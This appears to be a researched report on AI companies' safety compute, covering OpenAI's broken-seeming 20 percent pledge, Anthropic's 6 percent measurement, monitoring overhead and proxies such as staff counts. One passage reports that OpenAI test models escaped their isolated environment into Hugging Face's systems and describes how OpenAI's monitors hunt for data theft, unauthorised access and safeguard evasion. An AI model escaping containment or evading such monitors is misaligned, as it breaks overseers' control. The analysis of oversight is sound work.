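Tech Brew's account does not give the source of the figure. It mentions more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, but he left OpenAI before the company made the promise, so his notes cannot be the source. The New Yorker and Fortune may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not independently confirm each other.

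Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety work, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He said OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A promise of compute for safety is much easier to keep if safety-adjacent work counts toward it.

### Testimony under oath

Sutskever testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). His high opinion of the team is no surprise, since he had led it, but it shows that the company's chief scientist did not consider the work a side project.

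Rosie Campbell had worked on a different safety team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AI systems as capable as people. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that OpenAI came to focus less on research and more on commercial products. By this account, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her team and Superalignment. That date conflicts with Kahn's report, published in May, and with AI News, which also says Superalignment ended that month. Campbell or the reporter probably merged two events.

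Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products need a lot of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI could answer that commercial growth also funds safety research. In the example above, 1 percent of the fourth year's fleet is 27 units, which is more than a fifth of the 2023 fleet. Safety research can therefore get more compute even as its share shrinks, though the models that need study may also be much larger by then.

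The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promise on compute. The case concerned Musk's claim that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reports. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

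### Could anyone show that OpenAI broke the promise?

The evidence that the team ran short of compute is fairly strong. Leike said so under his own name, and Kahn's sources agreed that there was a shortfall, though not on when it began. The size of the shortfall is much less certain. The team's quarterly allocations would show how large it was, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them.

Even that record might not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI never said how much compute it would provide each year, so until then it can say that the rest is still to come. The company also never published how much compute it had secured in July 2023, and it didn't commit to reporting how much it provided.

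The broader wording of 2024 makes the promise even easier to meet. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that a new system for monitoring its models would add about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it monitors, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise. Suppose OpenAI applied the system to just 100 of the 2,700 units in the fourth year of the example. Monitoring would use another 20 units, equal to a fifth of the 2023 stock for the whole year. OpenAI could then say it had met that year's quota for AI safety without giving any compute to the problem it had set out to solve.

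Outsiders could have checked the promise if OpenAI had specified an amount of compute (for instance, 10,000 H100 equivalents each year until July 2027), defined which kinds of research counted, and set a date each year for publishing the amount used. The Superalignment team could then have cited the promised amount when OpenAI's leaders refused its requests.

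## How much compute do AI companies say they spend on safety?

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a measurement showing that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. OpenAI had never published such a measurement for the 20 percent it promised to safety. It has estimated the cost of monitoring its models, and has reportedly also said how much compute it moved from training to safety. These percentages measure different things, so the company with the highest one could be spending the least on safety.

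### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, Anthropic shared its methods to encourage other companies to publish similar figures.

The compute figure covers 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) as examples of work Anthropic counted as safety. Some projects advance both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, can make it both safer and easier to sell. When compute advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it called its estimate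 conservative, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

The effect of this rule depends on how much work serves safety and capability equally. Suppose that of every 100 units of R&D compute, 6 went to safety, 5 to such mixed work, and 89 to capability. The safety share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 8.5 percent if the mixed work were split evenly, and 11 percent if all of it counted as safety. The rule makes the estimate conservative only for evenly balanced projects. If Anthropic sorted the others by their main purpose, a project that was 60 percent about safety would count entirely as safety, which would raise the figure.

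Anthropic's S-1 implies that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the July week's 6 percent was typical and safety work ran on chips of average cost, safety compute cost about $356 million in those six months. That is not far below the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. It is about 4 percent of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the half-year, a smaller share than 6 percent because the 6 percent leaves out the chips that serve customers.

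According to Infobae, Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs less compute than training large frontier models. A safety team may have all the chips it can use and still be short of people. If 10 percent of a company's researchers worked on safety, and each used half as much compute as a researcher on another team, safety would account for only 5.3 percent of the compute.

This is a good reason not to treat 6 percent as a measure of how much Anthropic cares about safety. But low use can also result from scarcity, if safety researchers, like Andrew Dai at Google, don't ask for compute they don't expect to get.

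A single week's figure is also weak evidence about the rest of the year. One large safety experiment could raise safety's share of compute for a few days, and a new training run could lower it even if safety teams had as many chips as before.

### What the 12 percent measures

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, which news reports describe in conflicting ways. Soni, Infobae, Globes and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* all report that 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven R&D went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven work made up 12 percent of all R&D compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety spending.

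The first reading is much more likely. The four reports that support it appeared within about a day of Anthropic's post, while EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks later. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also fits the first reading better. It gives a range of 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research being done". However, it describes the purpose as "safety monitoring", which is narrower than the work Anthropic counted, and the total as the company's computing resources, which is broader than R&D.

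If the first reading is right, the two figures together reveal something Anthropic's critics and supporters might both want to know. Let *a* be the fraction of R&D compute that AI-driven work used, and *h* the safety share, in percent, of the remaining R&D compute. Then:

6 = 12 × a + h × (1 − a)

If AI-driven work used a quarter of R&D compute, safety work used 4 percent of the rest. The AI-driven share, *a*, cannot be much above one half, because AI-driven safety work alone would then exceed 6 percent of the total. So in July, roughly half or more of Anthropic's R&D compute went to work that AI did not drive.

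Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask whether automating AI research will speed up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic's figures are a little encouraging, since AI-driven research used a larger share of its compute for safety than other research did. Even so, 88 percent of the compute for AI-driven research went to capability work.

The difference between 6 and 12 percent may also come from what each total includes. Large training runs use an enormous number of chips and contain little safety work. If Anthropic counts these runs as human-driven, they lower the safety share of human-driven R&D compute, making the share for AI-driven work look high by comparison. In that case, safety researchers might be using AI agents no more than their colleagues do.

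### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the amount varies substantially between workloads. Because this is an estimate of extra compute, it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent.

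OpenAI expanded its monitoring after models it was testing broke out of their isolated environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Small detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every token, or short piece of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute to check the model's reasoning and its actions over time for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

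OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra, a newer model with stronger hacking abilities, uses tools. Most of OpenAI's compute may fall outside these rules, which don't cover pre-training or ordinary customer use of older models.

Even within a training run, the overhead can be well below 20 percent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and training software then adjusts the model based on the results. If the attempts use 60 of every 100 units of compute in a run, a 20 percent monitoring overhead on them adds 12 units, which raises the run's total compute by 12 percent.

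Press accounts were less precise. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports an extra 20 percent burden on "aspects of training", and Constantin's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) describes an overhead of about 20 percent on the work the system covers. Both are reasonable summaries. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first gives the overhead correctly but then describes it as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing AI models. That would be wrong even if OpenAI monitored everything in the cluster, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work are one-sixth of the total.

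A higher overhead is not necessarily better for safety. If OpenAI's engineers found a way to catch the same misbehaviour with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10 percent without reducing safety. Monitoring compute also grows with capability work. If OpenAI doubled its reinforcement learning, it would double its monitoring compute without giving any more to alignment research.

### The compute OpenAI says it moved

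OpenAI has also said that it moved existing compute toward safety. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in August, "We've shifted a lot of compute", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, thezvi. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes the company as shifting resources toward safety. The quoted remark includes no figure.

MIT Technology Review reportedly wrote in September that Mark Chen said OpenAI had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training to safety. This figure calls for more caution than the one in OpenAI's own post because its meaning depends on Chen's exact wording, which is uncertain.

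Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute, with 40 in training and 6 in safety. If Chen meant that safety gained 5 to 10 percent of all compute, it would now have 11 to 16 units. If he meant 5 to 10 percent of training compute, it would have 8 to 10. Either way, readers can't tell from the size of the change what share OpenAI started with. A company that went from 1 to 8 percent would have made a bigger change than one that went from 15 to 20 percent, but would still devote a smaller share of its compute to safety.

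The same August post gives a more specific sign that OpenAI prioritized safety, though it includes no number. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped many jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and it said it was moving safety and alignment work first. Secure chips were scarce, so this order affected how long safety teams waited to run experiments, but it would be easy to miss in an annual percentage of compute.

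OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. A pause can cost far more than a safety experiment but uses no safety compute, so the safety share of a company's compute leaves out what may be one of its most expensive precautions.

### Anthropic's delay and staff moves

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

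Anthropic also reported staffing changes in the announcement. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. For comparison, OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it.

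The move looks substantial, especially because it took people from the teams that build new models. But Anthropic's categories are broader here than in its July compute figure. Security includes protecting the company's technical secrets and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) from theft. This reduces the risk that someone dangerous gets hold of a dangerous model, and also protects Anthropic's business. If 80 of the 100 people went to security, for example, alignment research gained far fewer people than the headlines suggest. Reports of the announcement don't include how many people went to each area or how long they will stay in their new jobs.

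The delay also freed chips that Anthropic had presumably set aside for pre-training. The company could use them for safety research, for customers or for experiments that make the January model stronger. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company that delays training but keeps improving its methods builds up unused progress, which could produce a sudden jump later. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic announced one limit on its research, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained AI to work on future models.

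Amodei called the delay a significant concession because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, although one day's trading can have many causes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. The delay supports Amodei's claim in this instance, but how much Anthropic gave up will be clearer once the next model appears.

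### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI appear to have published no figure for safety compute, either as a share or an amount, though their leaders have taken part in the debate about slowing down. Globes reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call in September, and Ghaffary reports that Mark Zuckerberg wants AI labs to rely on independent evaluators.

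The lack of a published figure is not evidence that a company spends little compute on safety. DeepMind could be giving safety a larger share of its compute than Anthropic does, or a much smaller one. By Epoch AI's estimates, even 1 percent of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was between 10,000 and 25,000 H100 equivalents, which would be plenty for many safety experiments.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

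The table lists the 2026 figures. A level is the share of compute in use over some period, a change is an amount moved from one use to another, and an overhead is extra compute added to other work.

| Company | Date | Quantity | Total | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 September | About 6% to safety | AI R&D compute | 13–20 July | Level |
| Anthropic | 17 September | About 12% to safety, on the likelier reading | Compute for AI-driven R&D | 13–20 July | Level |
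| OpenAI | 18 August | About 20% extra for monitoring | Inference compute being monitored | Current estimate in August | Overhead |
| OpenAI | August | "A lot of compute" moved | Not stated | Not stated | Change |
| OpenAI | September | 5–10% moved from training to safety, reportedly | All compute or training compute; unclear | Not stated | Change |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Dozens of technical staff moved, then more than 100 others | Not stated | Under way in November | Change |
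| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | – | No figure found | – | – | – |

A ranking of companies by safety compute could be misleading. Suppose two companies have 100 units of compute each. The first uses 70 units for R&D and gives 6 percent of that, or 4.2 units, to safety. The second reports a 20 percent monitoring overhead, so it uses 2 units if it monitors 10 units of inference and 8 if it monitors 40. It uses more than the first company only if it monitors more than 21 units. OpenAI has not published how much of its inference it monitors.

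Even then, the comparison would be between one company's safety research and the other's monitoring. The second company might also run a large alignment programme that its overhead figure leaves out, and the first might monitor its agents with compute that it doesn't count as safety research. According to Mint, Anthropic does monitor its agents, with an automated check on every action before they take it.

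Even two safety shares calculated from the same total can include different work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a full disclosure in which a company uses 4 percent of its compute for R&D outside capabilities, such as safety research, and another 4 percent for classifiers that screen for misuse. The company's safety share is 8 percent if the classifiers are counted and 4 percent if they aren't.

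Companies also decide for themselves which projects count as safety. Anthropic's rule for mixed work tends to lower the safety share, and Westover and Sheffield (2026) favour a similar approach to doubtful cases in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable rule for the compute it moved. Outside review has started at Anthropic. The nonprofit METR examined internal data and estimated how fast the company's models are improving, but this estimate does not establish what share of compute goes to safety.

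For now, it makes more sense to compare Anthropic's figure with its own later ones. The company plans to publish its measurements regularly, and if the definitions stay the same, they could show whether safety's share is growing. But the share can also rise because other R&D shrinks. Suppose Anthropic normally uses 100 units of compute for R&D, including 6 for safety and 25 for pre-training. If pre-training is delayed and Anthropic uses those 25 units to serve customers, the safety share rises from 6 to 8 percent, although safety researchers have no more chips than before. The figure for December 2026 could be higher than July's for this reason alone, so Anthropic should publish the amount of safety compute along with the percentage.

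## What can outsiders learn from staff counts, publications and ratings?

Most AI companies publish no figure for safety compute, and Anthropic's covers only one week in July. Outsiders have therefore tried to judge companies' priorities from public information such as LinkedIn job titles, published research and policies posted online. These proxies are informative, but they can be badly misleading about how a company divides its compute.

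### Safety staff at four labs

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026) gives an outside estimate of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI). When the labs would not give her staffing figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, according to Mint, which reprinted the column. It found 373 people working full time on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic. By the same estimate, the four labs had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up at most 3.4 percent.

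The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants, who report flaws for a reward and are often not employees. It also counted people who work on security or protecting users' mental health, so the number studying how to control future models may be far below 373. But a search of public pages misses people who don't say online what they work on, and a title such as "member of technical staff" could belong to someone on any team. The total of 11,000 presumably includes salespeople and lawyers. If half of the employees were researchers and engineers, the safety share of technical staff would be nearly 7 percent.

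OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson the estimates were too low but declined to provide their own. Anthropic said safety was "not siloed into one function" and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. This is a reasonable objection. If 1,000 engineers outside Anthropic's safety teams each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time staff, nearly doubling the total. But a company that makes this objection could also add up that time and publish the result.

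In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company grades. The survey asked for the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers on each technical safety team, counting each person once, by primary team. This is a better design than scraping LinkedIn because it prevents double counting and separates research on future risks from the safety of current products.

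Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the safety of current products. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams and projects, Anthropic linked to its teams' web pages, and Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind returned the survey but appears to have left this question blank. OpenAI and Anthropic complained in March that Glass.ai's count was too low, but neither had given a corrected count by June.

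Glass.ai's count is also out of date. The staff moves Anthropic announced in November involved more than 100 technical employees, nearly as many as Glass.ai had found working on safety there.

### Safety's share of publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates how the share of safety research in three companies' publications has changed over time. Lennart Finke collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He gave each title to a Gemini language model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. If the probability of safety rounded to one, he counted the work as safety research. He then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

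Finke plots the shares as curves and describes the trends in words, without giving a percentage for each company. OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's showed a "very robust downwards trend". He concluded that people who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally.

The samples are too small to support much confidence in that ranking. For a year in which about half of a lab's posts concern safety, the margin of error of a 90 percent interval is roughly:

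margin = 1.645 × √(0.25 ÷ number of posts)

Anthropic averaged about 17 posts a year, which gives a margin of error of 20 percentage points. OpenAI averaged about 6, which gives a margin of 34 points. Finke's curves also use data from neighbouring years, so his intervals can be narrower, but this assumes that a lab's share changes smoothly. In a later version of his post, Finke notes that the companies' intervals overlap or nearly do.

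A blog and a paper index include different things, and more data would not solve this larger problem. A company's blog features a few results it wants the public to notice, whereas a paper index also lists routine work. Suppose a lab completes 100 studies in a year, 20 of them on safety. It publishes 16 of the safety studies but only 24 of the other 80, because it keeps its most useful capability research secret. Its blog features ten of the published studies, six of them on safety. Safety then makes up 20 percent of the research, 40 percent of the paper index and 60 percent of the blog. Comparing DeepMind's index with OpenAI's blog could therefore make the two labs look very different even if they were identical. Finke himself says readers should discount the gap between DeepMind and the other two, and thinks DeepMind's figure is closer to the true share of researchers' time spent on safety.

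One reader also pointed out in a comment on the post that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program seemed to have missed. Finke agreed and said a second version would need to include it. The omission could have produced the downward trend if Anthropic's safety researchers moved their work from the main site to the alignment blog over the years.

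The other objection was that DeepMind's many natural science publications make its safety share look small, while all three labs publish little of the research that improves their best language models. Finke replied that he expected successful results to appear after about six months. The commenter answered that frontier labs rarely share such results at all. If the commenter is right, publication shares probably overstate how much of the labs' work on language models concerns safety.

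Finke reports that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This is hearsay, but if true, DeepMind's index would understate its safety research as well as its capability research, and outsiders could not tell which it understated more.

### What the transparency index asks about compute

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose about foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many products. It awards one point for each of 100 indicators and isn't designed to measure safety work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents the fall as evidence that AI companies became less transparent,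 and lists compute among the major gaps.

Part of the fall reflects changes in the test and in the companies scored. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5. The nine companies that were also in the 2024 index averaged about 49, so adding the four lowered the overall average by more than 8 points.

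Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to write a transparency report, down from 74 percent the year before. Anthropic was among those that did not, so the researchers searched for its public disclosures with help from an AI agent. They did this for six companies, and the agent found extra information on an average of 13 indicators per company, so a careful human search can evidently miss a lot of what a company has published. Still, some of the decline in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

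Nine of the indicators concern compute. Eight cover how much a company used, the hardware, the supplier, the duration of training, or the energy, carbon and water involved. Only one covers how a company divides its compute. The table lists that indicator and the three others closest to resource allocation.

| Indicator | What it asks | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal compute allocation | How the company divides compute among teams building and releasing the model | DeepSeek, IBM and Writer; not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI |
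| Compute usage including R&D | Total compute used to build the model, with experiments | IBM and Writer |
| Organization chart | How the company organises the staff who develop and deploy the model | AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer |
| Model cost | What it cost to build the model | IBM and Writer |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine compute indicators. Google and xAI each got one point, for naming who provided their chips. Meta got that point and a second for disclosing its carbon emissions.

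None of the four definitions mentions safety, so a company could presumably satisfy them without revealing its safety share. IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, and was unusually open about cost. It estimated that its Granite model cost $10 million, with $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches (tests of different training settings), the final pre-training run and post-training. Wan and colleagues quote this as an example of good disclosure on cost, but it has no separate item for safety. IBM's score shows that a company can publish much more than the frontier labs do, although a $10 million model is not comparable to theirs and disclosing its details reveals fewer commercial secrets.

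The scores are based on disclosures from 2025, so they don't reflect Anthropic's later figure of 6 percent. That figure might earn Anthropic some credit for internal compute allocation in a future edition.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to judge the companies' safety practices as well as their disclosures. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the results across areas. It set no fixed weights for the indicators, so two experts could give different grades on the same evidence because they considered different things important.

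| Company | Grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

Small differences in this table mean little. OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C since the previous edition, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points.

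The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the experts more evidence in the company's favour. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so answering could easily have put it ahead. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice. For instance, it reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which did not answer the survey.

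None of the 37 indicators covers a company's safety compute, safety budget or number of safety staff. The survey included a question about team sizes, but the experts received the answers only as background. The closest indicators are "Technical AI Safety Research" and "Supporting External Safety Research". The first tracks published research, so it shares some of the weaknesses of Finke's study. The second covers mentorship, funding and model access for outsiders.

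OpenAI volunteered two amounts in its survey answers: $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health, and at least $1 billion that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has committed to invest within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. Neither shows what OpenAI spends on its own safety teams.

The choice of graders is also open to criticism. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers build their own safety controls. These objections are a good reason to read the evidence behind a grade before relying on it. The same panel judged both companies, so the objections don't explain why Anthropic scored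 eight times as high as Mistral, though a panel with different views on open models might have narrowed the gap.

### When the proxies disagree

In an invented example, two labs each have 2,000 employees and 100 units of R&D compute. Lab A studies the safety of small models and publishes almost everything it learns. Lab B trains large models to check whether its safety methods still work on them, and keeps most of the results private.

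| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time safety staff | 100 (5%) | 40 (2%) |
| Other staff who spend a fifth of their time on safety | 0 | 400 |
| Published papers about safety | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Response to surveys | Full answers | None |
| Compute for safety research | 2 units (2%) | 10 units (10%) |

Lab A looks better on staff counts, publications and probably ratings, but Lab B gives safety research five times as much compute. Lab B also spends more staff time on safety, because its 400 part-time contributors are equivalent to 80 full-time staff, which brings its total to 120. This doesn't show that Lab B is safer, because researchers might learn more from Lab A's low-compute experiments, and other companies can use its published results.

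The proxies are more useful for following one company over time. If Lab A dismissed half of its safety staff, a new LinkedIn count using the same method would probably show it within months. A fall in its safety publications would also be worth investigating, though the lab might have stopped the research or only stopped publishing it. Ratings would reflect a weakened safety policy or a refusal to answer questions, which would not show up in staff counts or publication shares.

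But Lab A could halve its safety compute from 2 units to 1 without changing its job titles or policies, and papers already under way would keep appearing. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. An outsider counting publications in December 2023 would have thought the Superalignment team was productive, but people familiar with its work later said it was short of compute.

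## What counts as safety compute, and can a company's figure be checked?

A company's safety compute can change a lot without the change showing up in staff counts or publications, so outsiders need the company's own figure and some way to check it. A record of which team used which chips would not be enough, because someone also has to decide which of the work was safety research, and much of what AI companies call safety research also makes their models more capable.

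### Research that serves both purposes

Training from human feedback is the best-known example of work that serves both safety and the product. People compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse to help with a weapon, but it also teaches the model to write clearer code, which customers pay for. The same training run does both, so even a perfect log could not show how many chip-hours went to safety.

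Interpretability research can help a company notice when a model is deceiving its users, and engineers can use the same tools to find out why the model makes arithmetic mistakes. Similarly, an evaluation of hacking ability helps a company decide whether a model is safe to release, but engineers can also use the scores during training to make the model a better programmer.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which purpose a project will serve. Suppose a safety team develops a method for predicting when a model will give up on a long task, in order to catch models that hide their failures. A year later, another team uses the method to train agents that can work longer. The company honestly counted the original project as safety, but the result may have done more for capability.

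### Do safety scores just measure capability?

A company might try to settle such cases by results, counting a project as safety research if it raises scores on standard tests called safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* that this can mislead, because the models that do well on these benchmarks may simply be the more capable ones. A company could then train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

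They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model:

capability score of a model = sum over all tests of (weight of the test × the model's rescaled score on it)

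This number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among the chat models, so it is a reasonable summary of general capability. Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100 percent if the rankings are identical and near zero if they are unrelated. With five models, it is 90 percent if the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours.

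| Benchmark | How it works | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | A language model grades answers to 80 questions with follow-ups | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People vote between answers from two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low. By that standard, MT-Bench measures capability about as well as the capability tests do. The Chatbot Arena result is less certain. It is based on only 26 models, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its 62 percent correlation runs from roughly 30 to 80 percent.

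Both benchmarks measure which answers people like, or which a model predicts they will like. Neither tests whether a model would deceive its developers, so the table provides little evidence about research on deception. Ren and colleagues included them because many labs present training on human preferences as safety work. The models are also old (one of the most capable was Llama 3 70B), and the exact percentages may differ for current ones.

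A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A more capable model may misunderstand instructions less often, which makes some accidents less likely. But the company would have got that improvement anyway by training a larger model, and if it counted the improvement as safety, it could report its largest training run as its largest safety project. Ren and colleagues would reserve the term "safety research" for goals that can be separated from general capability by measurement. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would correlate with capability, so sorting a company's projects by reading descriptions of them may be unreliable.

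### Where to draw the line

In a November 2026 proposal, Larsen and Dean classify compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. This includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities. Westover and Sheffield, writing the same month, also favour counting doubtful cases as capability work.

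Anthropic's method counts more compute as safety, because it leaves out only the projects that serve safety and capability equally. In the invented example below, a company uses 100 units of R&D compute, and three people classify the same projects. The first counts everything that helps safety, the second uses Anthropic's rule and sorts the other mixed projects by their main purpose, and the third uses Larsen and Dean's definition.

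| Project | Units | Anything that helps safety | Anthropic's rule | Larsen and Dean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and experiments with algorithms | 88 | Capability | Capability | Capability |
| Human-feedback training that serves both purposes equally | 6 | Safety | Capability | Capability |
| Hacking tests, mainly for safety, whose scores also guide training | 3 | Safety | Safety | Capability |
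| Looking for signs of deception inside a model | 2 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Testing ways to contain a misbehaving agent | 1 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Safety share | 100 | 12% | 6% | 3% |

All three people are honest and have the same information, but the highest share is four times the lowest. A company that publishes a safety share should therefore also publish the rule it used and examples of projects that were hard to classify.

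Larsen and Dean's definition would leave very little safety research if "any" effect on capability counted, because almost any study of a model teaches researchers something that might help them improve it. They describe the remaining category, "non-capabilities R&D", more loosely, as work with minimal side effects on capability. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use the exempt compute for large gains in capability.

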